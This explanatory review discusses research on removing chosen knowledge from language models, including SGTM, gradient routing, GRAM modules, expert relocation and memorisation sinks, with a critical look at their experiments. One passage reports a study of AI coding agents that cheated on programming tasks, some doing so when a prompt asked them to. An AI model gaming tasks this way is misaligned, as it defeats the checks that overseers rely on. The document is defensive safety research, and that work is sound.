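This figure probably makes SGTM look somewhat better than it is. Shilov and colleagues left out the vocabulary adjustment here to simplify the comparison between model sizes, so any superficial damage from ablation counts as successful forgetting. General damage counts too, since a model that is worse at stories in any language will have a higher Spanish loss. The figure also has a small bias against SGTM, because the embeddings learned from labelled Spanish too, and whatever they kept counts as leakage from the unlabelled stories.

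Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. The improvement can't have come from setting aside a larger share of the network, because all the models had one designated head and 64 designated neurons per layer. The designated share of the MLP therefore shrank from an eighth in the smallest model to a thirty-second in the largest.

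Shilov and colleagues find this encouraging, and contrast it with research on data poisoning, where the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so filters would have to become more accurate. But leakage is a ratio, and the larger models also trained on more text. The largest took about eight times as many training steps as the smallest, with the same number of stories per step, so it saw about eight times as much unlabelled Spanish at any given error rate. If the same absolute amount had leaked into both models, leakage would still have fallen by a factor of about eight. The poisoning research suggests that the absolute amount is what matters, and a falling ratio doesn't show that this amount shrinks.

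### Do the gradients show absorption?

To see whether absorption explains the low leakage, Shilov and colleagues ran new stories through a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, using no masks, and measured how strongly each story's gradient would change each group of parameters. The groups differ greatly in size, so the team divided the norm of each gradient by the norm of the group's parameter vector.

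Spanish stories mostly changed the designated parameters, and English stories mostly changed the retain parameters. The designated parameters also got much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. We would expect both results if absorption were happening.

The retain parameters fit the explanation less well. English stories produced only slightly larger updates to them than Spanish stories did, so it's surprising that so little Spanish ends up there. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the gradient's direction matters as well as its size. The measurement also describes a finished model with perfect labels, whereas absorption has to work early in training and with labels missing.

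Ward and colleagues tried similar measurements while fine-tuning on small reinforcement learning tasks and did not find a strong separation. They call their evidence for absorption weak. They also point out two ways that routing could limit what the retain parameters learn. The designated parameters could take a larger share of each update, which is what Ward and colleagues mean by absorption. Or the designated parameters could already predict the unlabelled data well, so that every update is smaller, which they call inoculation.

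In the two-weight network from the previous section, the unlabelled example moved both weights by the same amount, 0.25, so gradient sizes would have shown no separation. Yet the labelled example still halved what the retain weight learned, from 0.5 to 0.25, because it had already halved the error that the two weights then shared. Routing can therefore work without the pattern that Shilov and colleagues found, and finding the pattern doesn't establish how much of the benefit it accounts for.

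### Biology in Wikipedia

Biology is harder to separate from medicine and chemistry than Spanish is from English, and real labels are messier than simulated ones. Shilov and colleagues therefore pretrained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology.

The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Each article got only its highest-scoring topic, so an article about a disease might be labelled as medicine and still contain a lot of biology. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. A random 10% of the remaining text served as labelled retain data and the other 90% as unlabelled data. The designated part was again one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, this time out of 4,096 neurons.

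The experiment compared SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All models trained for the same number of steps, so those given filtered data trained on more text about the remaining topics.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because each further reduction takes more computation than the last. Shilov and colleagues trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve of the form $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $C$ the computation used in training. They used the curve to express each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with 38% less computation.

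| Compute penalty | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM had the highest loss on biology, and it kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The result held when models were compared at equal loss on retain data, so it isn't only because SGTM is a slightly worse model. A second experiment, with articles on the military and warfare as forget data, gave similar results.

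SGTM's 5% penalty on general knowledge (Shilov and colleagues also give it as 6%) is relative to an unfiltered model, but a developer choosing between SGTM and a filter needs to know how those two compare. The weak filter did as well on general knowledge as an unfiltered model with 10% more computation, which puts SGTM about 14% behind the weak filter.

Another experiment tested whether the outgoing weights are a source of leaks by leaving them unmasked in a version of SGTM. This version did better on general text, but at the same retain loss it forgot less biology than full SGTM or either filter. The earlier form of gradient routing was much less efficient. Its losses at the end of training were roughly those of the weakly filtered model a fifth of the way through.

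Much of SGTM's effect in the table comes from the model failing to learn biology, rather than from moving it into the designated parameters and deleting it. Even before ablation, the model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, presumably because one head and 64 neurons per layer were too small to hold the subject. Ablation then removed the biology it had learned. When Shilov and colleagues set aside 256 neurons and let biology articles update the embeddings and the MLPs' outgoing weights, the penalty was 30% before ablation and 88% after. This is much closer to storing knowledge in one place and then deleting it, but the ablated model knew more biology than either filtered model.

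### Relearning biology

Shilov and colleagues found that after ablation, the loss on individual tokens had risen moderately across much of the biology text, rather than sharply on a few words. This makes it unlikely that the model had only learned to avoid certain terms, which could also have produced a high overall loss.

They then ran a relearning test, fine-tuning all the parameters of each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss was as low as the unfiltered model's. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology. The model treated with RMU, the post-hoc unlearning method, took 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models each took 350.

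This test was demanding because the 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds as many as the biology articles in the original training data contained. SGTM clearly held up better than RMU, but its lead over the weak filter was only 25 steps.

SGTM also started from a slightly worse model, which could have slowed its relearning. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models from earlier checkpoints, when their general-knowledge loss was close to SGTM's. SGTM kept an early lead over the strictly filtered model for about 100 steps. Its biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, but the two then converged, and both models needed about the same number of steps to recover fully.

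Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had erased some of the biology only superficially and most of it more deeply. The convergence also bears on the unlabelled biology, because the weakly filtered model trained normally on all the biology in articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment. If SGTM had kept that material out of the retain parameters, the SGTM model should have taken longer to relearn biology than the weakly filtered model. It didn't, so either SGTM's advantage on unlabelled text was partly superficial or this test is too coarse to detect it.

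### Labels that miss a particular kind of text

The biggest weakness of the leakage figures is that labels were missing at random. Unlabelled Spanish stories were just like labelled ones, so what the designated parameters learned from the labelled stories was as useful as possible on the unlabelled ones.

Real filters tend to miss particular kinds of text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for dangerous biology that searches for blocked terms such as "pathogen" and sends only the documents that contain one to a classifier. A document that covers the same subject without using any blocked terms always gets through, however good the classifier is.

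The two-weight network gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the designated weight $b$ is only half as useful on text the classifier misses, so the prediction there is $a + b/2$. One labelled example takes $b$ to 0.5 as before. Training on the missed text then moves $b$ half as far as $a$ at each step, until the error is gone and $a$ is 0.6, compared with 0.25 when the errors are random and 1 with filtering. If $b$ were useless on the missed text, $a$ would reach 1, and routing would be no better than filtering.

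The Wikipedia test comes closer to real conditions, since the labelling mistakes were the topic classifier's own. But the same classifier chose the biology articles for the test set. If it consistently overlooks some branch of biology, the test contains little of that branch, and nobody would notice that the model had learned it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, acknowledge that their own evaluation has this problem. They interleave ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at predicting medical documents, and they warn that these steps can counteract missed documents only if their effects generalise beyond the labelled ones. They list a comparison with SGTM as future work.

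Routing worked even though the monitors Ward and colleagues used had systematic blind spots. They point out that routing fails if what the forget adapter learns from the flagged tricks doesn't carry over to the unflagged ones. Their tasks don't show how often that would happen with a realistic monitor.

Their largest experiment went back to random labels. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on records of AI agents doing programming tasks. Half the records contained cheating, and they labelled a random fifth of those. After they deleted the forget adapter, the model never cheated on 99 new tasks, even when a prompt told it to. Given the same prompt, a model trained without routing cheated on about 80% of the tasks. A model trained only on honest records cheated on about 30%, as did the model before any fine-tuning. Routing therefore kept the unlabelled cheating out of the retain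 adapter and also stopped the model from following an instruction to cheat that it sometimes obeyed before fine-tuning. When the prompt didn't ask for cheating, most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so those results are weak evidence about which method works best. Each method had only one training run.

### Tests on larger models

Shilov and colleagues relied on loss because their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge. Later research has used larger models, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) also found that a form of gradient routing removed capabilities far better than filtering when labels were incomplete.

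Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied SGTM's masking rule to large mixture-of-experts models that had already finished pretraining. Each layer of such a model has many parallel MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added eight new experts to every layer and continued training. Hazardous text updated only the new experts and the router, and general text updated only the original experts and the router. They then deleted the new experts and tested the models on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

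One of the models, Intern-S2, originally answered 83.4% of the biology questions correctly. With the masking rule alone, it still answered 68.4% correctly after the deletion. The masks had kept new hazardous knowledge out of the original experts but did not remove the knowledge already there. Further changes to the routing lowered the score to 64.3%, and a final round of RMU lowered it to 29.6%. Cloud and colleagues also failed to remove existing knowledge by routing during fine-tuning.

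Jin and colleagues also ran a comparison more directly relevant to unlabelled data. They fine-tuned the cleaned models without gradient masks on 250 million tokens of general instructions, after removing the life-science portions. In one run they left the new experts out, and in the other they put them back for the fine-tuning and then deleted them again. The rest of the model started with the same cleaned weights in both runs.

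On Intern-S2, the biology score rose to 64.6% without the new experts and to 55.0% with them. The gap was 20.2 points on Qwen3.5 and 14.4 on Gemma 4, the other two models. The new experts seem to have kept some of the returning knowledge out of the rest of the network, much as absorption would predict. But the router also sends related text to those experts, so the original experts processed less of it. The protection was also only partial, since Intern-S2's score still rose by 25 points with the new experts in place.

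## Can one training run yield several models with different knowledge?

Ablating the designated parameters gives a developer two models from one training run, one that has the knowledge in the forget data and one that doesn't. A developer dealing with several sensitive subjects may want more than two. A virology laboratory could use a model that knows virology but not how to break into computers, and a security firm could use the opposite. With filtering, each combination needs its own training run, so covering every combination of four subjects would take 16 runs.

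Roland and colleagues developed Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method meant to produce all 16 from one pretraining run. GRAM came out of a collaboration between AE Studio, a research and consulting company, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### One module per subject

GRAM adds neurons to the MLP in every layer and divides them into small modules, one for each sensitive subject. Everything else in the network, including the attention heads, the embeddings and the original MLP neurons, makes up the general weights. If $E_1$ is the original MLP and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the modules, the layer computes

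$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on the data sets these switches, so GRAM needs no learned router.

When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is on and the other modules are off. The module learns from every batch (the group of passages used for one update). The general weights always contribute to the prediction, but they learn from only a random subset of these batches. Roland and colleagues let them learn from 30% of the sensitive batches in their first experiment and 50% in the later ones. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the text is sensitive.

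GRAM always trains the general weights on general text. The modules are off, except in a set fraction of batches, when GRAM switches on one at random and trains it too. It does this because a user with the virology module has it on for every question, including those about cooking, and a module trained only on virology papers could interfere with those answers.

### Stories without aliens

Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio. They train a baseline, which is an ordinary model trained on all the data, and record how its loss on each subject falls during training. The compute ratio of another model is the fraction of that training the baseline needed to reach the same loss. For example, suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology is 3.0 after 6,000 steps and 2.9 at the end. A model with a virology loss of 3.0 then has a compute ratio of 0.6.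 In symbols,

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})},$$

where $\ell$ is a final loss and $L(s)$ is a smooth curve fitted to the baseline's loss after $s$ steps. A model that beats the finished baseline scores above 1. A score of 0 on a removed subject isn't a realistic goal, because general text also teaches a model a lot about predicting virology papers, such as English grammar. The useful comparison is with a filtered model.

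The first test used SimpleStories, two million short children's stories that a language model wrote, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, stood in for sensitive subjects. The model had 26 million parameters. Filtering required training five separate models, one on the other 44 topics alone and four on those plus one sensitive topic. After measuring how well the topics had been removed, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 stories from each removed topic.

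| Compute ratio | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came within about 0.02 of filtering in every column. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget data, but further fine-tuning almost completely undid its effect. DEMix scored lowest on removed topics only because it was bad at everything. It has no shared MLP, so the expert for each small topic had to learn basic English from that topic's stories alone.

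LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a trained model's weights fixed and learns an adapter, a set of corrections to some of its weight matrices, each the product of two thin matrices. Roland and colleagues first trained a model only on general stories, then trained one adapter for each sensitive topic. If the labels are perfect, deleting the adapters is guaranteed to remove what was learned about those topics, because the remaining model never trained on them. All methods except filtering used the same total computation, and LoRA used part of it to train the adapters, which probably explains its lower score on general stories.

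GRAM's stories also change when its alien module is turned off. Given an opening in which a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring noise, the model with the module on continues with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, Samuel sees tiny robots working in the fields. The text stays about as fluent, whereas Cloud and colleagues' story model produced broken sentences after ablation.

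Roland and colleagues also varied GRAM's two settings. When the general weights never learned from sensitive stories, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. The filtered models had a higher ratio on removed topics, 0.78, but this model was also worse at stories in general, so its lower ratio isn't evidence of more thorough removal. When the general weights learned from every sensitive story, the ratio rose to 0.97 on general stories and 0.89 on removed topics, and fine-tuning then raised the ratio on removed topics to 0.97.

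Randomly switching modules on during general batches also mattered. Without it, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all modules off but 0.87 with one module on. With a random module on in every general batch, the score with all modules off fell to 0.79 because the general weights had come to depend on the modules. Cloud and colleagues also saw this co-adaptation with virology. When a module was on in 40% to 80% of general batches, the model scored about 0.93 both with all modules off and with one on.

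GRAM still worked when the number of sensitive topics was raised from four to 20, although the ratio on removed topics rose from about 0.65 to 0.74. The sensitive stories made up a fifth of the training data regardless of the number of topics, so each module had less to learn from when there were 20. NULLs, a similar method from the same period, is meant for a much larger number of individual facts.

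### Four sensitive subjects

The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text from web pages, code and scientific papers. The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, with the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for the last. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Each module had 640 neurons per layer, compared with 6,400 in the original MLP.

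Averaged over five configurations, GRAM and LoRA nearly matched data filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, using a fifth of the training compute. They resisted fine-tuning on the removed subjects about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal. The fine-tuning data was only half a million tokens per subject, about 1.3% of what the original training data contained. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover part of the capability, even from a filtered model.

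It's surprising that GRAM did this well, given how much sensitive text the general weights learned from. They learned from half of the virology batches, and GRAM sampled virology text at three times its share of the data, so they saw about one and a half times as much virology text as in ordinary training, much of it repeated. But the virology module was on for all of those batches, so it had probably already reduced the error that the general weights would otherwise have learned to correct. Ward and colleagues call this effect inoculation.

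### Is GRAM better than LoRA?

The main test gives little reason to prefer GRAM to LoRA. In an earlier abstract, written when their largest model had two billion parameters, Roland and colleagues said that their method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the final paper, where LoRA was trained on an optimised mix of data, they found the two methods roughly equal. They point out that their test suits LoRA, because each subject is small and the model sees little of it. LoRA's thin adapter may not have room for a subject with far more text.

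The type of module doesn't seem to matter. In a test with 100-million-parameter models, GRAM and the method of adding modules to a finished filtered model each performed about the same with small MLPs as with low-rank adapters. The two approaches differ in that GRAM mixes in the sensitive text throughout pretraining, while LoRA adds it afterwards.

GRAM did better than LoRA adapters in two other tests, the first of which combined subjects. With all four modules on, GRAM predicted virology papers as well as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on. Switching on all four LoRA adapters made the model worse in every category. If modules couldn't be combined, a developer would have a handful of usable configurations instead of 16. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

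The other test used a 400-million-parameter model and removed the labels from half the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module on and all weights trainable. With all sensitive subjects removed, the compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap on sensitive subjects.

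This agrees with what Shilov and colleagues found with SGTM, but it has the same weakness, because the missing labels were again chosen at random. The 0.60 was also measured before any fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain after a relearning test.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, with sensitive text equal to 1% of the amount of general text. They compared versions that kept virology and lost the other three subjects.

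GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew, while general performance stayed near the baseline. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general language, which it can learn from other text. A larger baseline learns more that is specific to cybersecurity or nuclear physics, and a model trained without that data can't match it.

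These ratios are relative to a baseline that also improves with size. Roland and colleagues caution in their summary that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A 5-billion-parameter model without its cybersecurity module predicts cybersecurity papers better than a 50-million-parameter model without one. For judging what a malicious user could do with the model, absolute performance matters more than the distance from the baseline.

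Larger models also recovered less of the removed subjects under fine-tuning, but the test became easier to pass as models grew because the fine-tuning data stayed at half a million tokens per subject. That was about a fifth of the smallest model's training text on each subject and about 0.2% of the largest model's.

Roland and colleagues trained each method only once at the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology. They attribute this to a change in their code. In the smaller GRAM models, gradients from general text had leaked into the modules and weakened them, and the researchers had compensated by training those models on a larger amount of sensitive text. At 5 billion parameters they fixed the leak but kept the extra text. They also tested the fix without the extra text, in a single run at 200 million parameters. It raised GRAM's compute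 ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects at about 0.7. LoRA removed more in that comparison, with a ratio of 0.61 on removed subjects, but kept less.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM requires a new pretraining run, so it can't help a developer who already has a finished model. The relocation method that Jin and colleagues published in October 2026 starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. The original experts already hold the hazardous knowledge, so relocation has to weaken it there as well as store it somewhere new, whereas GRAM only has to limit how much of it enters the general weights.

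In each layer, the method finds the eight experts whose use increases most when the model switches from general text to hazardous text. It copies them, and the copies become the removable experts. It also scales the originals down by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7 so that they compete less for hazardous text. Setting the originals to zero would have severely damaged general performance.

Training then continues under a masking rule like SGTM's, with the attention modules and embeddings frozen. Because hazardous text can't change the original experts, their knowledge of it should fade as they adapt to general text. Two extra loss terms push the router to send most hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.

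Jin and colleagues tested three models on two subjects, biology and cybersecurity, and in four of the six cases they set the new experts' learning rate to zero during relocation. The new experts therefore remained near-exact copies of the old ones, and the hazardous text trained only the router. In those cases, the method was closer to duplicating knowledge and then degrading the original than to moving it.

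After deleting the new experts, Jin and colleagues used RMU to clean up what was left. They could then put the new experts back to get a full model for authorised users. These are the accuracies on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%:

| | Original model | Cleaned model with the new experts | Cleaned model without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% |
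| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% |

The models in the last two columns differ only in the new experts, so on Qwen3.5 those experts alone restored nearly all the lost knowledge. On Intern-S2 they restored much less at this stage, although later fine-tuning brought the full model to 78.6%. Cybersecurity knowledge was also harder to separate. Gemma 4's score fell from 50.8% to 29.4%, and the new experts restored only 9.5 points, so more of the knowledge was lost than moved into them.

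The model for the public also lost knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, Qwen3.5's accuracy on biology and health fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on everything else fell from 81.7% to 79.0%.

Much of the removal came from the RMU cleanup, and fine-tuning reversed that part. Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5 left a biology score of 62.9%, and the cleanup lowered it to 32.4%. Fine-tuning on general instructions without the new experts then raised the score back to 63.0%.

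With the new experts in place during fine-tuning, the score rose only to 42.8%, whereas a version that Jin and colleagues treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. In all six cases, relocation left the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning of any method that hadn't ruined the model. But the fine-tuning data contained no life science, so these results don't show how much hazardous knowledge the public model would regain if someone fine-tuned it on virology papers.

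Relocation takes far fewer tokens than pretraining. For biology, it took between about 210 and 270 million, less than 2% of what Roland and colleagues used to pretrain their 800-million-parameter model.

### Who gets which module

The intended use is to control access to knowledge by subject. Anthropic gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that gets a model with advanced virology, while everyone else gets the same model without it. Companies now train models to refuse dangerous requests and screen their inputs and outputs, but the knowledge remains in the model for anyone who gets around these defences. Removing a module takes away the knowledge stored in it, so rewording a request cannot retrieve it. Access can also be partial. When Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on its subject rose smoothly with that number and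 general performance stayed the same.

A company that serves all its users from one model also needs a reliable way to control which users can access restricted knowledge. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, added private experts to two layers of a finished mixture-of-experts model, froze the rest and trained the new experts to use software tools. Access to the private experts depends on trusted account data, not on anything in the prompt. Across 64 test scenarios, which included users posing as administrators, no private expert ran on any of the 96 occasions when access should have been denied.

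Huang and Singh don't claim that unauthorised users lack the capability, because the frozen model may already have it. The private experts raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72.0% on one test of tool use, but made almost no difference on another. A LoRA adapter of the same size reached 70.7% on the first test, so the private experts' main advantage was the reliable switch. The switch only controls which weights run. Keeping the knowledge out of the weights that everyone can use would require something like GRAM.

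Developers could also delete the modules before publishing a model's weights. According to AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has named this research as a promising way to make such releases safer. Protecting published weights is harder because attackers can fine-tune them on as much data as they can collect.

A reader of the announcement asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge. Roland and colleagues replied that the same question applies to filtering. They argued that a user would have to put a lot of virology text in the prompt, which a company running the model could notice. That answer doesn't cover models with published weights, because nobody is monitoring the prompts.

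Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect it would be difficult to build into a production system. They have measured only how well models predict text, not whether someone could use one to complete a dangerous task. Some sensitive subjects may overlap so much with harmless ones that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate them.

Nobody has yet shown how to instruction-tune a GRAM model (fine-tune it to follow requests). This stage changes the general weights after the modules have formed, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. The results of Jin and colleagues suggest keeping the modules during this stage and deleting them afterwards, but their models were mixtures of experts with a learned router, which GRAM doesn't have.

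## Can a model be built so that any one source can be deleted later?

With GRAM, a developer can remove a handful of subjects chosen before training, but requests to delete data are often much narrower. A publisher might want one book removed from a model, or a person might object to a single web page, and nobody knows in advance which of millions of documents will be affected. SISA handles such requests exactly, but must retrain part of the system each time. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, looked for a way to train a single model so that its memory of particular texts can be deleted without further training. They first tested the more obvious approaches.

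### Why memorised text is hard to cut out

Language models often memorise passages that occur many times in their training data. To study this, Ghosal and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 344 million parameters on children's stories, showing it 20,000 stories once and another 100 stories 128 times each. They used two existing methods to find the neurons most responsible for the memorised stories, and ablated those neurons. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random strings of tokens attached to the 100 stories.

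The better of the two methods removed the random strings with little damage to the rest of the model. It was much less effective at removing the ordinary stories, and it did more harm to the model's predictions on new stories. This makes sense if the model stores a memorised story partly in the features it uses for every story, whereas a random string has little in common with other text.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that ordinary training tends to produce this overlap. Their proof concerns a two-layer linear network. Earlier research had shown that gradient descent in very small steps, from a suitable starting point, brings such a network to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

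Suppose that memorising a story means raising one output by 1. The network could use a new weight of 1 that affects only this story, which adds 1 to the sum of squared weights. Or, if four general features are active on the story and their weights are close to zero, the network could raise each of those weights by 0.25. This adds only about 0.25 to the sum, so training will favour it. But removing the story later then means changing features that the network also uses for other stories.

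The proof assumes that the general solution has small weights and that some spread-out solution fits all the data. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the overlap is inherent to current training methods, but a proof about a linear network can't support a claim that strong. The experiment with the 100 stories is better evidence about transformers.

### Does forced separation solve the problem?

They next tried to keep memorised text apart during pretraining, using masks modelled on gradient routing. The repeated stories updated one group of MLP neurons and all other stories updated the rest, but both groups took part in every prediction.

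The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended up clearly worse at predicting new stories, even with all its neurons in place. Deleting the memorisation neurons made it worse still, and did more damage the longer the model had trained.

The slower learning is partly a result of the task, because the repeated stories were good examples of English and the masks stopped most of the MLP neurons from learning anything from them. This matters less for a developer who wants to remove virology, because the masks are meant to keep virology out of those neurons.

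The damage from deletion is a more general problem. It comes from the co-adaptation that Cloud and colleagues ran into with virology, and the two-weight network from earlier sections shows how this can happen even with perfect masks. The network predicts $a + b$, where $a$ is the general weight and $b$ is the memorisation weight. Both weights start at 0, and one memorised example raises $b$ to 0.5. On ordinary text the right answer is 0, but $b$ is still switched on, so the network predicts 0.5. The masks allow only $a$ to change, so training on ordinary text lowers it to −0.25, then −0.375, and on towards −0.5, where it cancels $b$. Deleting $b$ then leaves a prediction close to −0.5 on ordinary text, although the memorised example never updated $a$.

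Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network. Only the second layer learns, its weights start at zero, and the loss is the squared error. The network sees the memorised example once, and all examples resemble one another to some degree. The theorem compares the network after deletion, $f_d$, with a network $\hat f$ that never saw the memorised example:

$$\lVert f_d(x) - \hat f(x) \rVert \ge N \gamma (1-\gamma)^N c^2 \lVert x \rVert,$$

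where $N$ is the number of training steps since the memorised example, $\gamma$ is the learning rate, and $c$ measures how similar the examples are. In words, deleting the memorisation neurons does not give back the network that would have existed without the example.

In the informal statement of the theorem, the gap grows in proportion to $N$. The proved bound grows only until $N$ is about $1/\gamma$ and then shrinks towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, it peaks after about 100 steps. The theorem therefore explains why co-adaptation occurs, but the evidence that co-adaptation keeps getting worse comes from the experiment.

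Developers of the routing methods can reasonably reply that the theorem assumes the memorisation neurons stay on while the rest of the network learns from ordinary text. SGTM switches its designated parameters off whenever it trains on labelled retain data. If $b$ is off on ordinary text, the network predicts 0, $a$ has no error to correct, and deleting $b$ does no harm. Roland and colleagues' results for GRAM fit this, since the general weights came to depend on the modules when a module was on in every general batch.

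The reply doesn't cover unlabelled text, because SGTM and GRAM both train on it with all parameters switched on. Most of the text in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment was unlabelled, yet the ablated model was only slightly worse on general knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data. Training on the small labelled share with the designated parameters off therefore seems to have prevented most of the dependence on them.

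### How memorisation sinks work

Ghosal and colleagues solve the problem without masking gradients. In their small experiments, 70% of the neurons in each MLP are shared, meaning they are on for every document. The other 30% form a pool of "sink" neurons. Each document has an identifier that selects the same 30% of the pool every time the document appears, and the rest of the pool outputs zero while the model trains on that document. All the active neurons, including the shared ones, learn from the document. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

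Nothing directly prevents the shared neurons from memorising a story. The method relies on their forgetting it:

1. When a story appears, both the shared neurons and the story's sinks learn from it.
2. Other documents then change the shared neurons. They reinforce what they have in common with the story, such as grammar, and wear away what is specific to it. The story's sinks are off for most of these documents, so they change much less.
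3. When the story returns, its sinks already predict much of it. This leaves a smaller error, so the shared neurons learn less of the story than they did the first time.

For example, suppose the right answer for a story is 1 and the prediction is the sum of a shared weight and a sink weight, which both start at zero. Each moves by half the error whenever the story appears, so both reach 0.5. Other documents then reduce the shared weight by 80%, to 0.1, and leave the sink weight alone. The next time the story appears, the error is 0.4, so the weights rise to 0.3 and 0.7. If this continues, these are the weights just before each new appearance:

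| Earlier appearances | Shared weight | Sink weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.82 |

In an ordinary network, training on other documents would shrink both weights. Each would repeatedly fall from 0.5 to 0.1, then rise back to 0.5 as the network relearned the story.

Ghosal and colleagues saw these swings when they showed a model one story every 40 training steps. With sinks, the swings became smaller later in training and the loss on the story stayed lower. The sinks have to be off often enough to avoid interference, and the method broke down when each document switched on 70% of the pool.

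Co-adaptation is less of a problem because any given sink neuron is off for most documents, so the shared neurons learn to function without it.

### What the sinks removed

On the children's stories, the model with its sinks switched off predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data, and better than a model trained without the 100 repeated stories, so it had kept what it learned from them about stories in general. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. The loss of the model with its sinks off was about two thirds that of a model that hadn't memorised them, so some memorisation remained in the shared neurons.

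Ghosal and colleagues then pretrained models with 360 million parameters on 1 billion tokens, and models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens. The data was mostly web text, mixed with repeated copies of 5,000 children's stories. In ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories fell to as little as 1/200 of the loss on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of this gap at both sizes. The loss on new stories stayed close to that of ordinary training, and was no higher than that of a model that saw each story only once.

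This is good evidence that the method works outside a toy dataset, but up to half of the gap remained. The models also trained on only one to three tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the scaling experiments on GRAM. Nobody tried to extract the memorised stories with adversarial prompts.

The method also depends on giving repeated copies of a document the same identifier. It still worked when 10% of the repeated stories got the wrong identifier, but much less well at 50%. In the larger runs, the identifier was computed from the document's exact tokens. Two copies of a news article that differ by one word would therefore use different sinks, and the method would treat the text they share like text common to many documents.

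### A different set of sinks for every source

Switching off the whole pool removes the memorised part of every document at once, but a deletion request requires removing one source and keeping the others. In June 2026, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan adapted the sinks to do this in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, and called the resulting models NULLs.

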